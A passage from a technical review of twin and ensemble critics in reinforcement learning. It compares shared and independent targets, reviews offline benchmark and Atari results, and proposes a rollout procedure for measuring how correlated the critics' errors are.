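For example, suppose there is a single data point, where the critics start at 9 and 12. For an unfamiliar action whose weight on that point is 0.5, they start at 8 and 12. Training toward a target of 14 raises the unfamiliar action's values to 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5 and 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 13. With a target of 10, the values would be 8.5 and 11. The gap between the critics is 2.5 either way, so it carries no information about whether the target was right.

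*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for the variance between wide networks trained on fixed labels, which does not depend on what the labels are. Zanger and colleagues warn that the formula does not apply to critics that learn from their own predictions, because each critic then has different labels. Critics with a shared target, however, all have the same labels in every round of training, and Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that the variance between them is the same after every round.

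A shared target limits what the critics' disagreement can reveal. Zanger and colleagues trained 128 value functions independently on a chain of states in which the recorded agent had always taken the same action. They then estimated the values of policies that sometimes take an untried action. The value functions disagreed most near the beginning of the chain, where a policy still has many chances to take the untried action, and least near the end. Critics with a shared target would fit identical numbers at the recorded steps, so they would agree there even when the policy was about to take the untried action.

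Real networks follow these equations only roughly. Their kernels depend on the starting weights and change during training, so two critics can generalize differently from the same target and disagree more than the formula allows. The critics also rarely fit their targets completely before the targets change.

### Two ways of adding pessimism

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions to correct its mistakes. A value like the 14 in the example above can then remain wrong indefinitely. Many offline methods are therefore deliberately pessimistic, meaning that they lower the values of actions about which the critics disagree. Ghasemipour and colleagues compare two ways of doing this with an ensemble:

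- With independent targets, each critic learns only from its own next value. The agent combines the critics afterward by taking their mean minus their standard deviation.
- With shared targets, the agent already takes the mean minus the standard deviation when it computes the target, and it trains every critic toward the result. It combines the trained critics in the same way at the end.

In their review of the literature, the use of a shared pessimistic target was the more common choice, both offline and online.

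Their theorem gives the resulting value estimates for a fixed policy. Let R be the rewards in the data, and let the *next pairs* be each recorded next state together with the action the policy would take there. The matrix C contains the weights k(x) for all next pairs. Let δ be the part of a critic's random starting function that remains at the next pairs after training. Finally, B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … adds up effects over all future steps. After many rounds of training, the estimates are

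independent targets: BCR − sd(Bδ)

shared targets: BCR − B sd(δ),

where sd is the standard deviation over random starting weights. The term BCR is the average estimate without any pessimism, and it is the same for both. The penalties differ only in the order of two operations. Independent targets add up each critic's leftover errors over the future and then measure how much the sums vary, whereas shared targets measure the variation at each step and then add up the results.

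The order matters because some of the weights in B can be negative. With shared targets, the penalty is a weighted sum of standard deviations, so negative weights can make it negative and raise the value. This can't happen with independent targets, because the penalty is then itself a standard deviation. Suppose the weights for some pair are 1 and −0.8, and the leftover errors they apply to are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The penalty with shared targets is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, which raises the value by 0.6. The penalty with independent targets is √(1 + 1.6²) ≈ 1.9.

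Negative weights are common when a model extrapolates. A straight line through y₀ at position 0 and y₁ at position 1 predicts 2y₁ − y₀ at position 2. If both values are 10, the prediction is 10. Lowering y₀ to 7 raises the prediction to 13. In the same way, a pessimistic target at one state-action pair can raise the predicted value of another.

To check that this can happen outside infinitely wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear critics, for which the same equations hold. Each run had five episodes of five steps, with random 30-dimensional states and actions and a discount factor of 0.5. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded the runs in which training might diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the shared targets gave a bonus to at least one of the 25 next pairs.

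However, these data were pure noise, with next states unrelated to the actions, and a run counted if even one pair was affected. The simulation therefore proves that the bonus is possible and easy to produce, but not that it is frequent or large in tasks like Hopper. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that the possibility alone makes shared targets "fundamentally ill-formed."

They also write that independent targets always give pessimistic estimates. These estimates are always below BCR, the critics' own average, but they can still be above the true value. BCR depends on the data and the architecture, which all the critics share. If the architecture extrapolates badly and BCR is too high by 5, a penalty of 1.9 still leaves the estimate 3.1 too high.

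### Applying the theorem to the minimum of two critics

The theorem concerns the mean minus the standard deviation, but twin-critic agents take the minimum. For two critics these are equal, because the minimum is the mean minus half the gap between the two values, and half the gap is their standard deviation (dividing by the number of values). But the theorem uses the standard deviation over all possible starting weights, and a twin-critic agent has only one pair of critics.

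The algebra of the proof still applies to the minimum. After each round of training with a shared target y, the critics' values at the next pairs are Cy + δ₁ and Cy + δ₂, so their minimum is Cy + min(δ₁, δ₂). Repeatedly using this minimum in the next target gives the estimate BCR + B min(δ₁, δ₂). In wide networks, δ₁ and δ₂ are independent normal variables with mean zero, so their minimum is −0.564 sd(δ) on average. The average penalty is then 0.564 times the theorem's penalty for shared targets, so wherever the theorem predicts a bonus, twin critics trained on the shared minimum would also have one on average.

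This is compatible with the guarantee that Fujimoto and colleagues state for clipped double Q-learning. Taking the minimum never raises the target computed from a given pair of critics. But it can lower the targets of some state-action pairs more than others, and a critic that generalizes from these targets may end up with a higher value elsewhere.

The theorem also evaluates a fixed policy, so it doesn't account for an actor's tendency to select actions whose values are overestimated. It assumes that the critics fit each set of targets completely. And the infinite-width theory poorly predicted how disagreement behaved in the networks that Ghasemipour and colleagues trained.

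They tested this on a simple task where a point moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right end. They deleted all data from the middle third and evaluated a policy that always moves right by 0.1. With independent targets, 64 small networks disagreed most at states from which the policy must still cross the gap, as desired. But when they used the scaling that the theory assumes and widened the networks from 32 to 32,768 units, this pattern faded and the disagreement became very small. A different scaling, which lets even very wide networks learn features from the data, preserved the pattern. They hypothesize that feature learning explains the difference.

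The flaw in shared targets did not show up on this task. Both the shared minimum and the shared mean minus two standard deviations came close to the lower edge of the independent critics' estimates.

### Comparing shared and independent targets on offline benchmarks

Ghasemipour and colleagues call their agent with independent targets MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients). Each of its critics is a separate network that learns from its own target. The actor learns to maximize the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation, which is 4 or 8 in most experiments. An optional second penalty lowers the values of the actor's actions relative to the values of actions in the data.

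They tested MSG on two groups of tasks. The Gym tasks are HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, each with four datasets of differing quality, which makes 12 settings. In the antmaze tasks, a four-legged robot must walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite one. The data show it running along arbitrary paths, and it earns a reward only near the goal, so the agent has to join pieces of different paths. The previous best method they compare with is IQL (Implicit Q-Learning). The antmaze scores, out of 100, were as follows:

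| Antmaze dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large maze, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

To isolate the effect of the targets, they changed two lines of code so that all critics learned from one shared target, either the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. On antmaze, both shared versions failed completely with either 4 or 64 critics.

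The Gym results are less one-sided. With 4 critics, the shared minimum performed on par with MSG, but the shared mean minus standard deviation did significantly worse than both MSG and a single critic. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly in 7 of the 12 settings, while MSG's remained stable. An appendix to the paper describes the 4-critic results differently, with both shared versions much worse than MSG and the shared minimum about equal to a single critic.

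This is the most direct evidence that shared targets can do harm, because the agents were otherwise almost identical. However, on antmaze, each setting of the shared versions ran with only two random seeds, compared with five for MSG, and the summary of results reports the best setting for each method. The shared minimum also had fewer settings to try, because it has no multiple of the standard deviation to tune. A complete failure on every maze is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact size of the difference on Gym tasks is less certain.

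The experiments also indicate that critics with independent targets still share errors. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG could need its second penalty when a dataset covered only a narrow range of behavior, such as an expert's, or when small deviations had large consequences, as in Hopper and Walker2d. They explain the first case by the lack of data on inferior actions, which leaves the ensemble unable to predict the values of those actions accurately. Separate targets cannot add the missing information, because all the critics learn from the same dataset.

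### Too much optimism or too much pessimism

In the theorem, the danger is hidden optimism, but the antmaze failures may have the opposite cause. In *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained ten critics offline and then kept training the agent in the environment. They used the shared minimum on the Gym tasks and independent targets on antmaze, where they report results consistent with those of Ghasemipour and colleagues. However, they believe shared targets fail on antmaze because such targets are too pessimistic, which keeps the agent from trying unfamiliar actions it needs to solve the maze.

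Both explanations are compatible with the theorem's equations. When all the weights in B are positive, the penalty with shared targets is at least as large as with independent ones, because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. Suppose critic 1's errors at two successive steps are −2 and +2, and critic 2's are +2 and −2. With independent targets, each critic's errors cancel, and both values are correct if we ignore discounting. With shared targets, the minimum has an error of −2 at each step, so the value ends up 4 too low.

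The difference can grow very large over a long path. If the leftover errors at successive steps are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, the penalty is 100 with shared targets and about 7 with independent ones. A robot in a large maze gets no reward until it reaches the goal, so an accumulated penalty could easily outweigh that distant reward.

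The drop on Gym tasks with 64 critics also fits this explanation. For independent normal errors, the minimum of 64 critics lies about 2.3 standard deviations below their mean, compared with 1.0 for 4 critics, so the larger ensemble makes every shared target more pessimistic. But more critics would also increase any hidden bonus, so the result does not show which explanation is right. Measuring the values themselves would help, since the two explanations predict errors in opposite directions, but the comparison on these benchmarks reports scores.

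PBRL (Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Offline RL) is an intermediate design that partly separates the two effects. In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) give each critic a target based on its own next value, minus a penalty proportional to the ensemble's standard deviation. The penalty is the same for all critics, so it cancels out of their differences. The critics therefore keep their disagreement about the future, as with independent targets, but the pessimism accumulates from step to step. Wen and colleagues list PBRL among the shared-target methods that do poorly on antmaze, although its targets are not strictly shared. Its poor results there are thus some evidence that the cause is excess pessimism rather than a loss of disagreement.

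That evidence is weak, because PBRL has another component. Bai and colleagues found that penalizing the targets for recorded actions did not sufficiently control the values of unfamiliar actions. They therefore also sample actions from the current policy and train the critics to lower the values of those actions in proportion to how much the critics disagree about them. The need for this step is consistent with the wide-network formula, in which the targets fix the critics' values on the data and extrapolation determines their values elsewhere.

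### Later results, offline and online

Several later papers adopt independent critics without testing them against shared targets. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) compares several methods, including a version of MSG with five independent critics. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite the loss of independence as a reason large ensembles trained on a minimum may be redundant. A more expressive ensemble substantially improved their own agent on tasks that require joining pieces of different paths, but that result does not isolate the effect of the targets. The shared minimum also remains a reference method. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAC-N, An and colleagues' agent with N critics, as often needing a large ensemble for stable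 performance.

Conventional twin critics can help in mazes. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines FQL and ReBRAC, two strong offline methods that each use two critics, a practice the paper traces to TD3. Both did worse on a large antmaze task without the second critic, and ReBRAC's performance fell more. The paper's own method, ALBUM, uses a single critic and no target network. Whether an agent benefits from a second critic on a maze task can therefore depend on what else keeps its value estimates under control.

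FQL and ReBRAC also keep the actor close to the recorded behavior, which limits how often the targets contain unfamiliar actions. This may explain why a second critic helps them while shared targets failed in Ghasemipour and colleagues' agent. Nobody has shown this directly, and the comparison removes a critic instead of giving each critic its own target.

When an agent learns online, a shared wrong target should do less lasting damage. If both critics overrate an action, the actor is likely to try it, and the lower-than-predicted reward enters the replay buffer. The target in the opening example would then fall from 14 toward 10, and both critics' estimates would fall with it. Until then, the critics' agreement is as misleading as it is offline.

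The online evidence on shared targets is indirect. TD3 outperformed an agent from Fujimoto and colleagues that had two actors and separate targets, but that agent never took the minimum, so the two differ in the amount of pessimism as well as in whether the critics share a target.

*ENOTO* (2023) compares several ways of computing targets for an ensemble that is trained offline and then continues to learn online. The minimum over all critics was too conservative, and their plain average performed poorly. Taking the minimum of two critics worked best, either for a randomly chosen pair or averaged over all pairs. But Wen and colleagues found the minimum over all ten critics sufficient during online learning on the Gym tasks, although their agent also had extra training terms that smooth its values and its policy. These results concern how low a target should be and leave open whether giving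 each critic its own target would help an otherwise identical online agent.

### Independent targets on a shared network

In Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, MSG with 64 separate critic networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic. A *multi-head* ensemble avoids most of this slowdown because its critics share every layer of one network except the last, which has one output per critic. With 64 outputs, it ran at 88 percent of the single critic's speed.

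They tried this design and two others that share most of their weights. One of the others feeds several copies of the input through a single network, which returns a separate value for each copy. The other gives each critic its own small adjustments to a common set of weights. All three designs kept MSG's independent targets and were competitive on the Gym tasks, where the version with small adjustments did best. On antmaze, all three were very unreliable and failed with most settings, whether the ensemble had 4 members or 64.

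Independent targets were therefore not enough to match MSG when the critics shared most of their weights. A likely reason is that the common layers determine which states and actions the critics treat as similar, so an error in those layers affects every critic's value. But critics with common layers also share limited network capacity, and each critic's updates interfere with the others. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared scores but did not measure how correlated the critics' errors were, so their results cannot separate these causes.

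## Shared networks and shared data: controlled experiments on Atari games

Besides sharing a target, twin critics learn from the same recorded steps, and some agents build both critics on one network. The offline comparison reports only scores, which cannot show whether sharing data or a network correlates the critics' errors. Experiments on Atari video games give better evidence because they vary how much two value functions share and compare the predicted values with the returns the agent then collects.

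### How shared layers and shared data produce common errors

A value network for Atari turns the screen into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes each action's value as a weighted sum of them. In a multi-head design, each value function has its own final weights, called a *head*, on top of the same features φ(s). For a given action, write the true value as w*·φ(s) + g(s), where w* is the best set of weights for these features and g(s) is the part that no weights can reproduce. A head with weights wᵢ has the error

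(wᵢ − w*)·φ(s) − g(s).

The first term can differ between the heads, but −g(s) is the same for both. Suppose a state where the ball is about to hit the paddle is worth 8, and one where it is about to miss is worth 2. If the features are identical in the two states, each head has to give both states the same value, which will be about 5 with equal amounts of data. Both heads then overestimate the second state by about 3, so the lower of their two values is also about 3 too high. The features change during training, but at any moment both heads fail to distinguish the same states.

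Shared data can give both functions the same error even if they have separate networks. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its true value is 5. The replay buffer holds four records of it, three of them with a reward of 10. If both functions learn from all four records, both will estimate 7.5. If each function gets two of the records, one may get 10 and 10 and the other 10 and 0, for estimates of 10 and 5. The minimum is then correct, although one estimate is worse than before. In general, if each function averages n independent rewards and m of these are common to both, their errors have a correlation of m/n. Splitting n rewards into separate halves reduces the correlation to zero, but it makes each function's typical error √2 times as large.

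Splitting the data does not help with an action that no record contains. Both functions must then extrapolate from other actions, and they do so through the same features if they share layers.

### Two networks trained on identical data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how alike two networks become when they see the same data. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on identical batches in the same order, starting from different random weights. In each pair, an active agent played the game and collected all the data, while a passive agent only learned from that data. Each agent computed its own targets.

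The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions were less correlated. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states, averaged over 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and this got worse as training went on. Networks trained on identical data can therefore still make different errors, especially on rarely tried actions, where the data do little to override the starting weights. Taking the minimum of their values can reduce overestimation in those cases.

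Some of this difference came from the separate targets. When the passive network learned from targets computed entirely by the active one, it no longer overestimated relative to the active network. This setup is closer to twin critics, which also share a target. Yet the passive agent still played badly in all but the easiest games, so it did not rank actions reliably even when its values were at a similar level.

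Ostrovski and colleagues also showed that too little data can cause errors even when the targets are correct. They copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on new data generated by the original. In one version, the copy learned only to predict the returns the frozen agent actually obtained. It predicted them well for common actions but made substantial errors on rare ones, including some overestimates.

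In another experiment, the passive network used the first few of the active network's five layers and trained only the rest. The more layers it shared, the better it played, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer. This supports the idea that the shared layers largely determine how a network generalizes. But those layers came from an agent that could correct its mistakes by playing, and the experiment compared scores, not errors. If the other network overrated an action, sharing its layers would spread the mistake.

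### Three designs with different amounts of sharing

Nagarajan and colleagues varied the sharing between two functions that both take part in choosing actions. Their method, Deep Double Q-learning, comes in three designs:

- The two-head design shares all layers except the last.
- The two-branch design shares fewer layers and then splits into a separate branch for each function.
- The two-network design shares no layers.

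In all three, the functions evaluate each other's choices, as in the original Double Q-learning. Delayed copies of the functions choose and evaluate the action in each target, so the targets stay fixed until the copies are updated. Each function learns from its own random batch of 32 steps, drawn from a shared replay buffer.

The two functions train on different batches but mostly on the same data. The buffer holds a million steps, and each function trains on a batch after every eighth step of play, so it uses each record four times on average before the record leaves the buffer. Because the batches are drawn at random, about 96 percent of records train both functions. Rewards depend partly on luck, because a quarter of the time the simulator ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action, so a lucky reward can mislead both functions.

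Nagarajan and colleagues compared each design with Double DQN, which has one trained network and a delayed copy. They ran every method on 57 games for 50 million time steps, with five random seeds per game.

### How they measured overestimation

Training paused every 250,000 steps for an evaluation, in which the agent almost always took the action with the highest predicted value. For every state and action in the completed episodes, the researchers recorded the predicted value and the discounted return that followed. They measured overestimation as the average prediction minus the average return.

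Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so the returns in this comparison also use clipped rewards. When an episode reached the 30-minute limit, the agent's own final value estimate replaced the missing rewards. This had little effect, because no episode reached the limit in 37 of the games, and in the episodes that were cut off, discounting made the added value negligible for nearly all steps.

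The measure covers the actions the agent chose, whose values are the most likely to be overestimated because the agent selects actions with high estimates. But positive and negative errors can cancel in this measure, as they can in the averages for TD3.

Averaging also complicates the comparison with Double DQN. An agent with two functions acts on the average of their values, and the measured prediction is that average, whereas Double DQN has only one value. Averaging lowers the measured overestimation whenever the functions' errors differ. With ten equally good actions and unbiased normal errors of standard deviation σ, the highest average is too high by 1.54σ if the errors are identical, 1.33σ if their correlation is 0.5, and 1.09σ if they are independent. Some of the improvement over Double DQN could therefore come from averaging, even if the targets were no better.

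### Results for the three designs

Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned almost no reward. Its predecessor, DQN, had overestimated in all 49 games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested. The two-head design also generally overestimated, but less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. The two-branch design's estimates were lower still and the two-network design's were the lowest, and both designs often underestimated.

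We would expect this ordering if shared layers correlate the errors. Averaging the two functions cannot explain the underestimation, because the highest of several unbiased estimates is never too low on average. The functions must have learned values that were already too low.

The designs rank differently by score. Nagarajan and colleagues scaled each score so that random play is 0 and a human reference score is 1, then pooled the scores from all games and seeds and averaged the middle half. By this measure, the two-head design beat Double DQN by 31 percent, the two-branch design by 32 percent, and the two-network design by 23 percent. The two-head design also had a higher average score over the whole of training than Double DQN in 47 games.

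Individual games varied widely, as these final scores show:

| Game | Double DQN | Two heads | Two branches | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name This Game | 5,810 | 7,619 | 13,760 | 14,972 |
| Space Invaders | 3,544 | 5,609 | 9,559 | 7,593 |
| Seaquest | 6,415 | 19,617 | 30,658 | 9,693 |
| Phoenix | 6,246 | 14,372 | 5,121 | 5,085 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,710 | 13,596 |

Scores rose in Name This Game as the functions shared less, but fell in H.E.R.O. Across all 57 games, the two-network design scored higher than the two-head design in 22 and lower in 34. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend two heads as the simplest general choice, and two branches if overestimation is a major concern.

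Nagarajan and colleagues did not measure the correlation between the two functions' errors in these experiments. They inferred it from the overestimation, which also depends on how large the errors are and how quickly the functions learn. Separate networks may learn more slowly because each must learn its own features, whereas two heads both train the layers they share. A network that learns slowly can underestimate because its values start near zero and lag behind the agent's improving returns. The consistent order of the three designs makes correlation a plausible explanation, but slower learning could produce the same order.

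The designs also never take a minimum, so their link to twin critics is theoretical. In the earlier calculations with ten equally good actions, a lower correlation reduces both the error of the other function's value and the error of the minimum, so separating the networks should reduce overestimation in both methods. But the two-network design often underestimated without a minimum, and adding one would probably have lowered its values further.

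### Giving each function its own data

To separate the data as well, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each function its own replay buffer, half the usual size. They stored each new step in one of the two buffers, chosen by a coin flip, so no step trained both functions. They tested this on 11 games. Results on five of them predict results on the full set well, and the other six are common in studies of overestimation.

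Nagarajan and colleagues found that separate buffers substantially reduced overestimation in both designs they tested. With two heads, overestimation moved closer to zero and scores fell slightly. With two networks, the estimates dropped even further and scores fell sharply. This last agent, whose two functions shared neither layers nor data, did worse than agents with either kind of sharing. They suggest that each function must generalize better when the data are separate, and that shared layers make this easier because they still learn from both buffers.

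Separating the buffers also changes how often each record is reused. Each function is trained on half as many records but receives the same number of updates, so it uses each record eight times on average instead of four. Heavy reuse can hurt performance by itself. In another experiment on the same games, the functions shared a buffer but received twice as many updates, which also raised the average to eight uses. Scores fell in both designs, so part of the damage from separate buffers may come from overfitting to fewer records. A cleaner test would give each function as much separate data as it had with the shared buffer, which requires twice as much play.

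The experiment with more updates also shows that less frequent training does not explain the main result. Double DQN normally trains after every fourth step of play and Deep Double Q-learning after every eighth, so Double DQN's errors have more chances to compound. But the two-head design still overestimated less than Double DQN when it trained just as often. When Double DQN trained half as often, its scores stayed about the same, so the lower rate of training alone does not account for the better scores of Deep Double Q-learning.

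### Four differences from clipped double Q-learning

Nagarajan and colleagues contrast their method with the rule that TD3 and SAC use. The four departures from Double Q-learning are easiest to see next to each other:

| Part of the update | Deep Double Q-learning | Clipped double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A separate one for each function | One for both |
| Value of the next action | The other function's value | The lower of the two values |
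| Choice of the next action | Each function chooses its own | One policy chooses for both |
| Data in each update | A different batch for each function | The same batch for both |

Separate targets, action choices and batches can each give the functions different errors, but clipped double Q-learning removes all three. Only the random starting weights still make the twin critics differ. If two critics with the same architecture started with identical weights, training on the same batch and target would change both in the same way. They would stay identical, and their minimum would equal the value of a single critic.

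Deep Double Q-learning starts both functions with identical weights, and training on different batches soon makes them differ. Nagarajan and colleagues chose this because two functions that learn from each other are hard to train if they begin far apart. In three games that they show for the two-network design, different starting weights lowered the scores when the delayed copies were updated more often than usual. In many other games, different starting weights had no effect. Twin critics need different starting weights because these are their only source of private error.

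We therefore cannot infer the error correlation of TD3's critics from the amount of overestimation on Atari. TD3's critics are separate networks, as in the two-network design, but they share more of everything else. Nagarajan and colleagues restrict their method to discrete actions and write that combining it with agents such as TD3 and SAC is possible in principle but "not seamless".

### Separate data in continuous control

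The closest counterpart for robot tasks is Fujimoto and colleagues' two-actor version of Double Q-learning, which used a shared replay buffer. Two later papers split the data, but they studied ensembles of whole agents and reported only returns.

*SUNRISE* (2020) combines five SAC agents. It compares training every agent on every recorded step with including each step in each agent's training data with probability one half. Training every agent on all the data usually worked best. The paper suggests that splitting the data makes learning less efficient, and that different starting weights may provide enough variety because each Q-function has its own target. Twin critics have less of this variety because they share a target, which does not preserve their initial differences.

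*Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2021) found the same with five actor-critic agents on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Returns were lower when each agent received each step with a probability of one half than when every agent received every step. But each agent has its own pair of twin critics, and the steps were assigned to whole agents. The two critics in a pair still learned from the same steps and the same target, so the test did little to change the correlation between them.

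In the same paper, removing the minimum within each pair lowered returns, so using five agents with separate targets was not a substitute for it. Weighting the updates by how much the ensemble disagreed, a technique from *SUNRISE*, did not make up for the drop.

Returns are also a poor guide to error correlation because ensembles can perform poorly for other reasons. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) shows that agents that share a replay buffer can each perform worse than an agent trained alone, since most of their data come from the others' behavior. In continuous control, the effect was clearer with a smaller buffer. Similarly, Ostrovski and colleagues found that on Atari the passive agent improved substantially once 10 to 20 percent of its data came from its own play, and caught up fully at 50 percent. Twin critics with one actor do not face this problem in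 the same form, because a single policy collects the data for both.

None of these continuous-control experiments gives the two critics different data or different architectures and measures their errors. The case for separating them in TD3 or SAC therefore rests on the mechanisms and the Atari results. The Atari results also show that scores can fall when the functions have too little in common. Separate networks don't guarantee different features either. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) trained an agent with two separate networks on Catcher, a simple game, and at some points in training the two had become extremely similar in every layer.

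## Measurements of how alike critics become, and trials of penalties that push them apart

Nagarajan and colleagues had to infer the correlation between their value functions' errors from the amount of overestimation. Measuring it directly requires knowing each critic's error, which means comparing its estimates with the return the policy actually obtains. Most published measurements compare the critics only with each other, so they cannot distinguish critics that make the same mistakes from critics that are both accurate.

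### Similar values do not imply similar errors

Two accurate critics have highly correlated values because both follow the true ones. Let V be the variance of the true values over the state-action pairs in a test, and suppose the errors are unrelated to the true values. The correlation between the critics' values is then

(V + ρσ²)/(V + σ²).

If the true values have a standard deviation of 10 and the errors a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two critics' values is 0.990 for independent errors and 0.999 for errors with ρ = 0.9. Very different errors can also produce the same value correlation. A correlation of 0.98 could come from independent errors about a seventh as large as the spread of the true values, or from errors about three-sevenths as large with ρ = 0.87.

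The critics' disagreement cannot replace the measurement either, because any error they share cancels out. Zou, Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *CARE-VI* (2026). Their agent considers several candidate actions for the next state and uses the disagreement between two critics to decide how many to keep. To allow for shared errors, they add a fixed minimum amount of uncertainty. They checked this amount on simulated normal noise, partly shared between the critics, so the check does not establish how much error trained critics share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about disagreement within panels of language models that judge answers.

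### A rollout procedure for measuring error correlation

A direct measurement needs a saved agent and a simulator that can start from any stored state. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from such a state. The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the actor and both critics at one point in training.
2. Draw states from the replay buffer. For each state, take the actor's own action and several others.
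3. Set the simulator to the state, take the action, follow the frozen actor from then on, and add up the discounted rewards. If the actor or the simulator is random, repeat this and average the returns.
4. Subtract the return from Q₁(s, a) and Q₂(s, a) to get the errors e₁ and e₂.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each error, and the correlation between e₁ and e₂. Do this over all the pairs and again among the actions within each state.

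The correlation within states matters most for the actor's choice, because an error that raises the estimated value of every action in a state equally doesn't change their ranking. The benchmark in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) replays the same moment of a simulated fire with each of 20 actions to find each action's effect on the return. Four critics predicted the team's return well, with R² between 0.91 and 0.95, but their errors about the effects of single actions were 9 to 16 times as large as the errors from assigning every action an effect of zero.

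Randomness in the returns can create a false correlation, because step 4 subtracts the same noisy return from both values. If the critics' errors are independent with a variance of 1, and the averaged return has noise with a variance of 1, the measured correlation is 0.5. Subtracting the average of one set of rollouts from Q₁ and the average of a separate set from Q₂ leaves no shared noise in the covariance. The variance of one critic's error can be estimated by subtracting each average from that critic's value and taking the covariance of the two results.

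Hopper's simulator has no randomness after the starting state, and neither does TD3's actor during evaluation, so one rollout per state-action pair is enough for TD3. SAC's actor samples its actions, so its returns vary between rollouts. Its critics' values also include a reward for randomness, which the measured returns must include too. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.006 at ρ = 0.9. Pairs from the same episode provide less information, but the measurement would still take little compute compared with training.

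Several papers already carry out most of these steps. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics*, sampled 1,000 states from the replay buffer on Walker2d, ran the current policy from each, and compared the average return with the average estimate. *SARC* (2023), a modification of SAC, saves the actor and critic every 10,000 steps and reports the mean squared difference between the critic's value and the return from the start of an episode. *QSIM* (2026) tracks the value estimate minus the actual discounted return for teams of agents in a combat game. *RE-SAC* compares an ensemble with returns, but counts only the closest critic's error in each state. This measures how accurate the ensemble could be if the best critic were always chosen, but not whether the critics err together.

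No published study appears to report the correlation, ρ, between twin critics' errors against real returns, so papers that use ρ in their formulas assume a value or leave it unspecified. *AWD3* (2021) rejects the assumption that the errors are independent, because both critics learn from the same transitions, and keeps ρ as an unknown. Saglam and colleagues assume a moderate correlation, which they attribute to TD3's delayed actor updates.

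### Fifty critics and a test of independence

For the test that rejected independence for most of the data, Lee and colleagues trained 50 critics for 3 million steps on hopper-random, a dataset produced by a Hopper agent with random weights. The critics shared a target built from the lowest of their values. The test data came from hopper-full-replay, the replay buffer of an agent that had learned to hop expertly.

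Researchers used a chi-squared test to check whether the critics' values were independent. The test compares how often combinations of values occur with how often they would occur if the values were independent. The significance level was 2.5 percent, so independent values should pass about 97.5 percent of the time. The critics' values passed only 30.4 percent of 1,000 tests, which is strong evidence that they were related.

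The hypothesis concerns the critics' values instead of their errors, so the result does not measure ρ. If a test combines several states, differences in the true values make the critics' values dependent even when their errors are independent. If it uses a single state and action, the true value is a constant, and subtracting it does not change the spread. But an error common to all 50 critics also moves every value by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

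In an appendix, Lee and colleagues report pairwise correlations between the values of 10 critics, drawn at random from the 50, over 256 state-action pairs from the test data. The values were uncorrelated before training and strongly correlated after it. Critics that had all learned accurate values would also be correlated. But many of the test states are ones a random Hopper agent would rarely reach, so shared extrapolation is a more likely explanation there than accuracy. Comparing the values with returns would show which explanation is right.

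The critics' values can also become highly correlated while the gaps between them caused by their starting weights remain. If two critics begin 0.5 apart in an unfamiliar state and training raises both by about 50, the 0.5 gap hardly affects the correlation. The matrix is therefore compatible with the wide-network theory, in which the critics keep some of their initial disagreement on unfamiliar state-action pairs.

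The 30.4 percent of tests that failed to reject independence do not show that the critics were independent in those cases either, because a test with too little data can miss real dependence. With 50 pairs of observations, a standard correlation test at the 2.5 percent level misses a true correlation of 0.2 about four times in five. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 with 80 percent probability would take nearly 4,000 pairs. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, a correlation that small was enough to turn a slight underestimate into a slight overestimate.

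Test settings can also change the share of data that passes. Lee and colleagues ran a related test that sorts the 50 values into bins to check whether they are uniformly distributed. For the same critics, the share of data that passed rose from 20 percent with 10 bins to 51 percent with 50 bins.

### A penalty based on random matrices

Lee and colleagues then added a penalty intended to make the critics independent, and called the method SPQR. It relies on Wigner's semicircle law, which describes the eigenvalues of large symmetric matrices whose entries are independent and random with mean zero and variance 1. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize how a matrix stretches space. When divided by the square root of the matrix's number of rows, they spread between −2 and 2 in the shape of a semicircle. A pattern shared by the entries can push an eigenvalue outside the semicircle, and Lee and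 colleagues call such an eigenvalue a spike.
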